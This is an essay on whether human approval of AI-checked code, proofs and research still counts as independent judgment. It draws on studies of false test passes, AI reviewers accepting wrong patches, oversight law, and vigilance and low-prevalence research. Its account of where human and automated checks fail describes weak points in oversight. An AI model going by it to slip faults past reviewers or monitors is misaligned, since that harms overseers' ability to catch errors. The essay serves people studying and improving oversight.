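# Human Sign-off on AI-Checked Work: Rubber-Stamping and the Erosion of the Human Base of Trust

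## People who sign off on work that machines have checked

AI systems now write software, mathematical proofs and research papers faster than people can read them. Automated tools, many of them AI systems themselves, check much of this output. A human reviewer usually still looks at the result and approves it, nominally as the last check before the work goes into use. Other people rely on the work partly because someone signed off on it.

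In a simple example, customers of an online shop get an error when they type the discount code "Summer10", because the shop's database holds it as "summer10". A developer gives the problem to an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a task in many steps without further instructions. The agent changes the shop's software so that it converts whatever the customer types to lower case before looking it up. The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed change to shared code that others can inspect before it takes effect.

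The change then goes through a verification tool, which can be any automated check that reports pass or fail. Here the tool is the shop's test suite, and every test passes. An AI reviewer may also check the change. GitHub, a widely used site for developing software, offers one called Copilot that usually finishes in under 30 seconds. Finally, a colleague opens the pull request, sees the green ticks, reads as much of the change as seems necessary and clicks "approve". GitHub treats this last step as a real safeguard. According to its *Review output from Copilot*, where a project requires approvals, they must come from someone other than the person who set GitHub's coding agent to work.

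The fix is wrong. The shop also has codes stored in capitals, such as "VIP20", which worked before the fix and will now fail for everyone. Nobody had written a test with a capitalised code in the database, so the test suite produced a false pass, meaning that the tool reported wrong work as correct. Only the colleague can now catch the mistake before it reaches customers.

### What a pass establishes

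Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, separate three parts of any automated check: the claim the author wants to establish, the artefact the tool runs, and the verdict it returns. In the shop, the claim is that discount codes work however customers type them, the artefact is the new code plus the handful of inputs in the test suite, and the verdict is a green tick. A good tool makes the step from artefact to verdict reliable, but it doesn't help with the step from claim to artefact, where the shop's test inputs left out capital letters. How much room this leaves for error depends on the kind of tool.

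A test suite is a collection of small programs, each of which runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A pass means that the code behaved as expected on those inputs. *SWE-ABS* (2026) investigated how much faulty code passes by writing stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, which developers of AI agents use to measure their progress on 500 real bug reports from open-source projects. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that the stronger tests rejected 2,682 (18.6%) of 14,446 AI-written patches that had passed the original ones. In a manual review of 100 such patches, *SWE-ABS* found that 47% contained logic errors and another 35% handled the main case but missed edge conditions.

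An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a change and gives an opinion on it. It can notice things that nobody thought to test, but a pass means only that it found nothing it counted as a serious defect. Shen and colleagues gave three Claude models 90 patches to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong. The models could read the surrounding code and run tests. At low effort, they accepted between 65% and 78% of the wrong patches, depending on the model. At high effort, a setting that lets the models think longer but costs more, they still accepted between 45% and 51%. They seldom rejected correct patches (27 times in 315 reviews). Some of the acceptances of wrong patches are defensible, because for 32 of the 55, the original bug report may not have specified the behaviour that the stronger test requires.

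A monitor checks what an AI system does while it works, including the commands it runs, the text it produces and sometimes its written reasoning. It raises an alarm when something matches what its designers set it to look for. The absence of an alarm is evidence about how the system behaved, but it doesn't show that the work is correct. The shop's agent deleted no files and touched no payment data, so a monitor would have raised no alarm even though the fix was wrong.

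A benchmark result describes a model or a method rather than a single piece of work. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic grader, and a high score means that the model usually passes the grader on tasks of that sort, which doesn't guarantee that people would accept its work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written pull requests, most of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified grader. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that had passed. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The figure is better evidence of the gap between passing a grader and satisfying maintainers than of what current agents can do, because some objections were to style rather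 than correctness, the agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest agent dates from late 2025. Graders can also reject correct work. OpenAI found that benchmark tests can be too strict, because developers originally wrote them to validate one particular change and not to define what any correct solution must do.

The proof checker gives the strongest guarantee of the five. It is a program that goes through a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows. The best known is Lean. A pass means that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but that statement may not be the one the author had in mind. Eigner and colleagues tested the claim that the largest value of the function *x*·e^(−*x*), for *x* of zero or more, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, about 0.36788. Lean confirmed a proof that the claim is false if 0.37 is read as an exact value, and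 another that it is true if 0.37 is read as a rounded value. Both results are correct, and only the author can decide which one answers the question.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts at once, with formal Lean versions of about 42% of the main results. It is easy to ask an author about a single claim about one function, but Eigner and colleagues point out that human referees could not read such a release in any reasonable time. They expect software, increasingly operated by AI agents, to do most of whatever checking takes place.

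### Where the chain of checkers ends

Adding a second checker often helps when the first is imperfect. A shop that runs both tests and an AI reviewer will ship fewer bugs than a shop that runs tests alone. But people who trust a fix because the AI reviewer passed it still need a reason to trust the reviewer. If their reason is that another AI checked it, they need a reason to trust that AI too. Agreement among several AI systems does not help much, because, as Eigner and colleagues note, two systems that misread a claim in the same way will also agree about it.

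A better answer is that the AI reviewer has a good record. People trust thermometers for much the same reason, without understanding how they work. But we can establish such a record only if we have another way to tell right verdicts from wrong ones, and with AI checkers, that other way can itself involve AI. To learn how many wrong patches the Claude models accepted, Shen and colleagues first had to know which patches were wrong. They began with the strengthened SWE-ABS tests, which a language model had partly written and whose developers had inspected all 500 tasks by hand. Language-model agents then rechecked the 90 labels under written rules, each of the three authors checked 30 patches, and the first author ruled on every proposed correction. Eleven labels changed. The AI checker's measured error rate thus depends on tests that an AI helped write, on labels that AI agents helped correct,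 and ultimately on a few people who read the patches.

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, went further than most people would in checking the checkers. Security analysts use programs called solvers to find out, for example, whether an attacker has any path into a system. Anyone can inspect a path that the solver finds, but a report that none exists leaves nothing to inspect. Philipp therefore accepts such a report only when the solver also produces a certificate, a step-by-step proof that a small separate program can check. AI agents wrote the whole system, including the programs that check the certificates, so Philipp used a verifier called Verus to check the fast versions of those programs. Verus relies on a solver, z3, which has a history of bugs, so Philipp ran z3's answers through the certificate checkers too, and they certified all 3,726.

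This checking rests on Isabelle, a proof assistant in which a small core program checks every theorem. Without such a foundation, it would be circular and worth little. The suspicion was justified, because Philipp found soundness defects, which can cause a false result to be accepted as proved, in three existing proof checkers and five solvers.

Every product of the system comes with what Philipp calls a trust manifest, a list of what users still have to take on trust. The list includes Isabelle's core, some compilers, a few programs that read input files, and the human review of specifications. A specification is a statement of what a program, proof or experiment has to establish. Nobody reads the generated code or the proofs, but a person decides what to build and checks whether each specification expresses what they meant. Philipp acknowledges that the system can protect a specification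 from tampering but cannot guarantee that it is right. If the shop's specification had been "convert the typed code to lower case, then compare", an agent could have correctly proved that the faulty fix met it.

The manifest is based on an old idea in computer security, the trusted computing base. The US standards agency NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines it as all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a system's security policy. The security guarantee can fail if a part inside the base fails, but it still holds if parts outside the base misbehave. "Trusted" means that everyone depends on the parts inside the base, whether or not those parts deserve it, so engineers try to keep the base small enough for somebody to examine all of it.

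The human base of trust is the same idea applied to people. It consists of the judgments that people make for themselves and on which confidence in AI-checked work ultimately depends. It includes a mathematician's judgment that a formal statement expresses the intended theorem, and the judgment of a colleague who looks at the discount fix and thinks of "VIP20". If judgments like these are wrong, adding more machine checks on top of them will not correct the error. An approval belongs to the base only if it is independent, which roughly means that the reviewer would probably have withheld it had the work been wrong. A reviewer who approves because the ticks are green is repeating the tool's verdict, so that approval is not part of the base.

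In one respect, the analogy with computers overstates how reliable people are. The core of a proof assistant treats its millionth proof exactly as it treated its first, but we can't be sure that a person will. Engineers also shrink a trusted computing base deliberately and record what is left, whereas a human base of trust could shrink through habit alone, even if every approval is still on file.

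### Review in 2026

For most of the history of software, reviewers could keep up with the code being written. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, attributes this to luck, since a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Agents now write code faster than senior engineers can read it, while human reading speed has not changed.

Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported in November the results of a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. LeadDev questioned 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished the survey. Some 47% said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those same agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Half said that the number of pull requests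 per developer had risen by at least a quarter since they adopted AI tools, and 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and so has a commercial interest in concern about review capacity. The answers are also people's own impressions, not measurements. They are good enough to show that agents commonly review their own code, but not to establish exactly how common the practice is.

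Taken at face value, the answers suggest that human review is still common. According to Kerner, 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. It is less clear how thorough those reviews are. Some 58% said that they understand the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% said that they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests, which repeats by hand what the tool has already done. About three quarters always or usually have a person verify what an AI review tool flags, which is sensible but does not catch problems the tool fails to flag. Only 22% said that their organisations track the defects that reach users, so most have no figures on how often their reviewers miss something.

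Teams can now also remove the person from some approvals. Since September 2026, an approval from GitHub's AI reviewer can count toward the number a project requires (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default, and a person must still approve the work where administrators leave it off. Administrators can also limit the option to particular files.

A similar arrangement is spreading to mathematics and scientific research, including AI safety research, and in each field people cite the human sign-off as a reason to trust the work. How strong a reason it is depends on what the person does before signing off. After the tools have reported success thousands of times and nearly always been right, does the person approving the next piece of work still exercise independent judgment, and can anyone else reasonably rely on that approval?

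## What makes an approval an independent judgment

Suppose the agent had fixed the shop's discount codes correctly, by converting both the stored code and the typed code to lower case. The faulty version, which converts only the typed code, looks much the same and also passes the test suite. Would a colleague who approves the correct version have refused the faulty one?

The same question can test any approval. If the work had been faulty and the tool had still passed it, how likely is it that the reviewer would have refused it? An approval is an independent judgment if the reviewer would probably have refused the faulty version. If the reviewer would almost always have approved it anyway, they are rubber-stamping, however long they spent reading. The test has to assume that the tool passes the faulty version, because a reviewer who only repeats the tool's verdict will also refuse faulty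 work whenever the tool does.

Nobody can replay a single approval with different code on the screen, so in practice the test applies to how a reviewer behaves over many pieces of work. The natural measure is the conditional catch rate, *c* = P(refuse | wrong, pass), which is the probability that the reviewer refuses wrong work that the tool passed. It has to be compared with *f* = P(refuse | right, pass), the probability that the reviewer refuses correct work that the tool passed. The reviewer's verdict depends on the quality of the work only to the extent that *c* is higher than *f*. Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and "probably" marks a rough line at one half.

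Both numbers depend on some agreement about what counts as wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses hiring software that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is a sign of unfairness by the provider's standard, but the person overseeing the software may not consider a difference of one candidate unfair. If that person approves the result, it is hard to tell whether they deferred too much to the software or hold a different view of fairness. The case of a shop that turns away valid discount codes is easier, because people are more likely to agree that this is wrong.

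### Two reviewers and 10,000 results

In a hypothetical example, a team produces 10,000 results, of which 200 are wrong. The verification tool stops 190 of the wrong ones and no correct ones. The other 9,810 pass, including 10 wrong ones, or about 1 in 1,000. Two reviewers, Vera and Tom, each look at all 9,810 and never refuse correct work. Vera catches half of the 10 wrong results, so 5 go into use, while Tom catches 5% of them, so on average 9.5 go into use.

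Vera approves 99.95% of what she sees and Tom approves 99.995%, a difference of four or five refusals over nearly ten thousand decisions. Both approve almost everything because almost everything that reaches them is right, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer checked the work carefully. Nor does a lower rate, since a third person could get one by refusing one result in a hundred at random.

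| Reviewer | Wrong results left | Correct results refused | Approval rate | Catch rate on all 200 errors, tool included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera, who catches half of the false passes | 5 | 0 | 99.95% | 97.5% |
| Tom, who catches 5% | 9.5 | 0 | 99.995% | 95.25% |
| Someone who repeats the tool's verdict | 10 | 0 | 100% | 95% |
| Someone who refuses 1% at random | 9.9 | 98 | 99% | 95.05% |

The last column shows why a catch rate on all errors can mislead. If reviewers also sign the refusals of the 190 results that the tool stopped, and those refusals count as their catches, the rate is 0.95 + 0.05*c*. Even a reviewer who reads nothing gets at least 95%, and the better the tool becomes, the less the reviewer can affect the figure.

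Testing reviewers without the tool does not show how often they would catch the errors it misses. Suppose the tool finds 190 of 200 errors and a reviewer working alone finds 160, or 80%. Those 160 could all be among the 190 the tool finds, or they could include all ten it misses. The reviewer's catch rate on the tool's false passes could therefore be anywhere from zero to 100%, depending on whether people tend to miss the same errors as the tool.

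People who rely on the results need the conditional rate. Vera's approval lowers the chance that a passed result is wrong from about 1 in 980 to about 1 in 1,960, while Tom's lowers it only to about 1 in 1,030.

Some regulators have nevertheless looked to the approval rate. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes European and British data-protection guidance under which a decision should count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Frequent agreement is a reasonable ground for suspicion when the algorithm is often wrong, but with a tool that is right 999 times in 1,000, Vera would fail this test along with Tom.

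### Hard cases

An approval is an independent judgment if the reviewer would have refused a faulty version. When all the work is correct, a careful reader and someone who clicks without looking leave the same record, so only a trial with real or planted faults can reveal the difference. Asking reviewers is a poor substitute. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) notes that people's measured contribution to a joint decision can differ from the contribution they believe they made.

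The Wisconsin Supreme Court used a different counterfactual in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It upheld a prison sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed it even without seeing the defendant's score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. The test here instead keeps the tool's output the same and changes the case. A judge who gave every defendant the same sentence would satisfy the Wisconsin court but fail this test. Green objects that a score serves no purpose if it may only confirm what the judge would have decided anyway. Reviewers of AI-checked work don't face that dilemma, because they can leave most of the checking to the test suite, read only for what the tests can't cover, and still be independent on the false passes, where independence matters.

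Someone who reads only the tool's report will usually have a conditional catch rate of zero, because a bare "pass" looks the same whether the work is right or wrong. A fuller report could help a little. If it listed the discount codes used in the tests, a reader might notice that none of the stored codes had capitals. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, similarly argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a person who accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it has in effect left the decision to the machine. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

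Suppose a reviewer reads one result in five, chosen at random, and catches 90% of the false passes she reads. Only her approvals of the results she reads are independent judgments. Someone who sees her signature but doesn't know which results she read has to use her average conditional catch rate, which is 18%. Her sampling is much better at showing that the tool makes mistakes. If there are ten false passes among the 9,810, she has about an 86% chance of finding at least one. Finding one could justify a closer look at the whole batch, but it would not make her approvals of unread results independent.

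A reviewer who checks only the specification judges some faults independently but not others. If eight of a proof checker's ten false passes come from bad specifications, and the reviewer catches half of those and nothing else, the conditional catch rate is 40%. With a test suite, the proportions could easily be reversed, and the same reviewer would catch only 10%. A catch rate therefore applies only to a reviewer working with a particular tool on a particular kind of work, and a trial has to use the kinds of faults that tool lets through.

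Measuring *f* as well as *c* is necessary because a reviewer might refuse work at random. Someone who rolls dice and refuses 60% of everything would "probably" have refused a faulty version, but would have been just as likely to refuse a correct one. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection problem. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to raise an alarm, and random refusal shows only the readiness.

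A measure that leaves out this distinction can give odd values. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the human share of a joint outcome as H(Z|Y)/H(Z), where Z is the outcome, Y is the tool's output and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The ratio is the fraction of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the tool's output is known. For the 10,000 results, where the outcome is whether a result goes into use, the formula gives Vera a share of about 4.5%, Tom about 0.6%, and the person who refuses 1% at random 42%. Douer and Meyer assume a rational operator who aims for the best outcome, so they did not design the formula to detect arbitrary refusals. It measures how much people influence the result, whether or not they exercise judgment.

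The last case is a capable reviewer who has no authority to refuse. She sees that "VIP20" will fail, but her manager requires a signature by five o'clock whatever she thinks. Her approval is not an independent judgment, even though her opinion is, because she would have to sign either version. Something similar happened in Poland's employment service, which used a program between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers could formally override the result, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference.

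An outside auditor who can publish a refusal but can't stop the release still controls the verdict, so the auditor's approval carries information.

### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. In their account, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power means being able to take an action that would make a relevant difference. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see when and how to act. Self-control means being able to decide on that action and carry it through, which someone may lose through exhaustion or because the job is too dull for a normal person to stay attentive. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. They sum up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions,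 because the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility.

These conditions help explain why a catch rate is high or low. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide the knowledge condition into three parts. Overseers need the relevant information, must notice it and must interpret it correctly. To refuse the faulty discount fix, the shop's colleague needs access to the list of stored codes, must notice that some contain capitals and must realise that the new program code will no longer match them. The colleague also needs permission to hold up the change. A failure at any of these points is enough to cause a mistaken approval.

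The counterfactual definition differs from both accounts. It requires neither power over the outcome, as the auditor example shows, nor good intentions. A reviewer who hunts for mistakes to embarrass a rival may have an excellent conditional catch rate. The definition also counts every false pass equally, whereas Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm. If Vera caught five spelling mistakes and missed five payment errors, she would still have her 50%, but her employer would have good reason to be dissatisfied. The definition is narrower because it is meant only to establish what other people can infer about the work from an approval.

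Green doubts that people can meet conditions like these. He surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms, of which 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but they suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information without depending on it. Green argues that letting people disagree with an algorithm doesn't help much if they do it badly. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system thought the matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly override risk scores, but often to detain people whom the algorithm would have released, and their overrides are harsher when the defendant is Black.

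Green's standard is whether human involvement improves decisions overall, which is stricter than independence. If Vera caught her five false passes but also refused 1% of the correct results, she would throw out 98 good ones. Her approvals would still be independent, but her involvement might do more harm than good. Much of the evidence concerns predictions about people, where nobody can know at the time whether the algorithm is right. The shop's colleague can type "VIP20" and see what happens, which should make independent review easier. Even in Green's field there are exceptions, such as child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His practical conclusion, that organisations should show their form of oversight works before they rely on it, applies here too.

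European law only partly ensures independent judgment. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make effective oversight possible, including by enabling overseers to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. Sterz and colleagues point out that the text says little about overseers' intentions, which matter in practice. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that issued automated demands for the repayment of welfare benefits, staff could in theory override the system, but EDPS reports that many processed notices without proper review because performance targets rewarded volume. An inspector with a checklist would find reviewers, training and an override button, and could miss this problem. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum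 describe the choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which are expensive. Only an empirical test can establish a conditional catch rate.

### Responsibility without control

Being "in the loop" means only that a process includes a person at some point. *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop* observes that a three-second approval and a careful one look identical on a compliance dashboard. Legal responsibility is a separate matter, because a rule can assign it to someone regardless of what that person can notice or prevent. For example, US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does.

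*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes what can happen when a person keeps responsibility but control moves elsewhere. The human operator can become a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame for an accident and protects the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the tanks that cooled the reactor. Operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full while cooling water drained away. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but watching the indicator more closely would not have helped, because it showed a full tank during the emergency, much as a test suite shows green ticks for a false pass.

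Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, and a few well-known accidents cannot show how common the pattern is. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. Only patients' reports of pain could have alerted the technicians. The press blamed the computer.

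Blame can also be partly deserved. Police in Detroit arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that, according to Green, was clearly wrong. The officers could have looked at the evidence and refused to act on it, so they failed to judge independently. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work and said that facial recognition had not failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the software's vendors more responsible than the officers for choosing to put such a system into use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a condition called tracing, which is met when what a system does can be traced to a person who understood it and could influence it. Tracing the Detroit arrest this way leads to the chief and the vendors as well as the officers.

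## Why people miss rare errors during long periods of checking

Suppose the shop's colleague has the authority to refuse the discount fix and knows enough to see that it will break "VIP20". The colleague may still miss the fault, either because it comes late in a long afternoon of reviewing or because nearly every earlier change was fine. Psychologists call the first problem the vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch. The second is the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Both occur in people working without an automated aid, so trust in a machine can't fully explain missed errors.

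### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews searching for German submarines missed more and more radar signals as their watches went on, although they were well trained and had every reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In the experiments he published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank white surface in equal steps, one per second. They had to report the occasional jump of two steps at once. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives the rate as 12 jumps in 20 minutes, or about one in every hundred movements.

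Some participants kept watch for two hours. National Academies Press' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half hour, then declined more slowly. In later studies with other tasks, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15 minutes.

A half-hour break fully restored performance. In another version, participants were also waiting for a telephone message. When it came after an hour, encouraging them to try harder, their performance rose sharply. Telling people to expect more signals at a particular time made no difference.

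The telephone result is hard to reconcile with the most intuitive explanation, that watching uses up a limited supply of attention. If the supply had run out, a phone call should not have restored it. Sharpe and Tyndall, in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, raise a similar objection based on how quickly people recover after short breaks. The explanation does have some support, however. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, cite studies in which harder tasks produced steeper declines and lack of sleep made matters worse.

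A rival explanation is that watching is boring, so people's minds wander. Participants report more unrelated thoughts as a task continues, and they often do better when the task is more varied. Boredom is a weaker explanation for declines in complex, engaging tasks. Other researchers combine the two ideas. In one account, people have as much attention as before but gradually lose control over where it goes. In another, they unconsciously keep weighing the task against other things they could be doing. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review 75 years of this research and expect that no single explanation will be enough, because several causes often operate together.

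### Sensitivity and criterion

A count of missed signals can't show whether people have become worse at seeing them or more reluctant to report the ones they are unsure about. In the early 1960s, psychologists began using signal detection theory to find out which it was.

We can model a reviewer as feeling some degree of suspicion about every piece of work. Faulty work usually arouses more suspicion than correct work, but some correct work looks odd and some faulty work looks fine. Sensitivity (*d*′) is the difference between the average suspicion for faulty work and for correct work, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer objects.

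Suppose suspicion follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 0 for correct work and 2 for faulty work, so that sensitivity is 2. The table shows what happens at three criteria, using the earlier example of 9,810 results that passed the tool, 10 of them wrong.

| Reviewer objects when suspicion exceeds | Share of faulty work missed | Share of correct work refused | Faults caught, out of 10 | Correct results refused, out of 9,800 |
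|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 8.4 | 1,555 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 5 | 223 |
| 3 | 84% | 0.1% | 1.6 | 13 |

The reviewer is equally good at telling right from wrong in all three rows, but raising the criterion from 1 to 3 increases the miss rate from 16% to 84%. A reviewer might raise it because, at the lowest criterion, catching eight faults means holding up more than 1,500 good results, and the people who produced them would soon complain.

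To miss fewer errors without refusing more correct work, the reviewer has to become more sensitive, for example by typing "VIP20" into the new version of the shop. If sensitivity rose from 2 to 3 and the criterion stayed at 2, the miss rate would fall from 50% to 16%, and the reviewer would still refuse 2.3% of correct work.

In vigilance experiments, people usually adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal as time passes, so they report fewer real signals and raise fewer false alarms. Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from non-signals, also falls. A 1995 review of 138 experimental conditions found that it fell in the great majority. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many of these tasks are so easy that people raise almost no false alarms even at the start. The false alarm rate then can't fall much further, so a stricter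 criterion shows up only as more misses, and the usual formulas can wrongly indicate a loss of sensitivity.

To test this, Thomson's group asked people to watch a series of words for the names of four-legged animals. For some participants, the series also included other animals, which are easier to confuse with the targets than household objects are. When the researchers compared only the responses to these two kinds of animal, they found that the criterion had become stricter but sensitivity had not fallen. Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to conclude that sensitivity never falls. They also raise a third possibility, that people sometimes stop attending altogether. When researchers reanalysed one large study with a method that allows for such lapses, they found evidence of lapses instead of the loss of sensitivity that the study had seemed to show.

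One reason people adopt a stricter criterion may be that they learn how rare the signals are. Craig analysed 30 published experiments in 1978 and found that participants tended to report too many signals at first, then cut back towards the true number. If that is right, part of what looks like fatigue is people adjusting to how rare signals are.

### When almost nothing is wrong

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published experiments on how rarity affects visual search. They asked people with no special training to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. According to Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, participants missed significantly more of the tools when 2% of the pictures contained one than when half did, and they raised fewer false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate in an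 artificial baggage task rose four-fold when the share of cases containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. In a news story carried by elEconomista, Wolfe gave similar figures for 13 volunteers who looked for guns and knives. They missed about 7% of the weapons when 50% of cases contained one and about 30% when 2% did.

A stricter criterion produces more misses and fewer false alarms. The effect reverses when targets are common. In an experiment whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010), 98% of the bags contained a target, and people raised more false alarms. They did not answer "yes" any faster, although that was nearly always the right answer, which suggests that the shift is not just due to haste.

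Besides changing their criterion, people give up sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look at fewer of the objects in each picture. Some misses may also be slips by people who have got used to pressing the "nothing there" key. Making people take longer doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried forcing slower responses and having two people search together, and neither improved detection of rare targets.

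Rare targets are easier to miss even when the overall number of targets stays the same. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people looked for two types of target and were more likely to miss whichever type was less common. A general loss of vigilance would not explain this difference, because it should affect both types.

Professionals are also prone to missing rare problems. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe asked radiologists to read a set of 100 breast X-rays, half of which showed cancer. With the radiologists' consent, they also slipped the same 100 cases into a hospital's ordinary work over many months. Only three or four in every 1,000 women screened in North America have cancer, and the added cases hardly changed how rare it was in the hospital's work. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in ordinary work, more than double the rate in the separate set. Rarity may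 not explain the whole gap, because reading a special set of test cases may itself make people more careful.

Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which newly trained airport screeners examined five sets of bags in the same setting. Only the fourth set contained many banned objects. The screeners were better at finding the objects in that set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth, where the objects were rare again.

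The effect does not always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Signal detection theory makes that explanation plausible. If sensitivity were 5 instead of 2, a reviewer with a criterion of 2 would miss only about 0.1% of the faults. People may therefore keep noticing glaring errors even when such errors are rare.

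### From pictures to code and proofs

Mackworth's participants could miss a signal by looking away for a second, but a code reviewer can reread a line, take a break or come back the next morning. Hemmerich and colleagues report that people do better in vigilance tasks when they control the pace, and they cite a study of people reading breast X-rays in which the readers' sensitivity did not decline over time. Other researchers, however, have found declines similar to Mackworth's in realistic studies of automated driving and in surveillance work. Hancock's argument that the decrement is largely a product of experiments that force people to keep watch therefore seems too strong.

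The complexity of a task doesn't reliably predict whether performance will decline either. In several experiments from the 1960s, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources of signals for hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. In another experiment, which used three displays, the decline was unusually steep.

There is little evidence from tasks closer to reviewing. The animal-name experiment involved reading, but only one word at a time. In a 1977 inspection study, Craig and Colquhoun found a substantial decline within a session, but they could explain much of it by people adjusting to the true number of faults. Shalev compares vigilance to looking for spelling mistakes in a long text, but only as an illustration. Reviewers of code or proofs plausibly get worse during a long session, but there is no good reason to expect the decline to begin after half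 an hour, as it did in the clock experiment. Watching an AI agent's commands scroll past as it works is closer to that experiment, because the agent sets the pace.

The low-prevalence effect is a better guide to code review than vigilance experiments are. Wolfe points out that, unlike the brief signals in those experiments, the images in screening tasks stay visible until the expert decides to move on. Rarity can therefore cause misses even when people have all the time they want. A radiologist gets much of the evidence for a suspicion by looking, whereas a programmer may have to trace a discount code through several files, and a mathematician may have to try a definition on examples. The decision to stop looking could therefore matter more for programmers and mathematicians than their criterion for calling something an error.

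Research on radiologists' eye movements traditionally divides missed abnormalities into three groups of roughly equal size: those the radiologist never looked at, those they looked at for less than about half a second, and those they examined at length but did not report. The shop's colleague could make the same three mistakes by never opening the list of stored codes, skimming past "VIP20", or noticing the capitals and deciding that they don't matter. A stricter criterion would explain the last mistake, but giving up early better explains the first. None of these experiments had people review code or proofs, so the size of the effect there is a guess.

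Even the direction of rarity's effect on reviewers is uncertain. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, contrasts the tendency to miss rare targets with the finding that people sometimes widen a category as examples of it become rare. A reviewer who hardly ever sees a real bug might start treating clumsy variable names as bugs, and so reject more work without necessarily catching more of the faults that matter. Cox examines whether feedback helps determine which of the two effects occurs. Many code reviewers probably get little feedback, since few organisations in the LeadDev survey track the defects that reach users.

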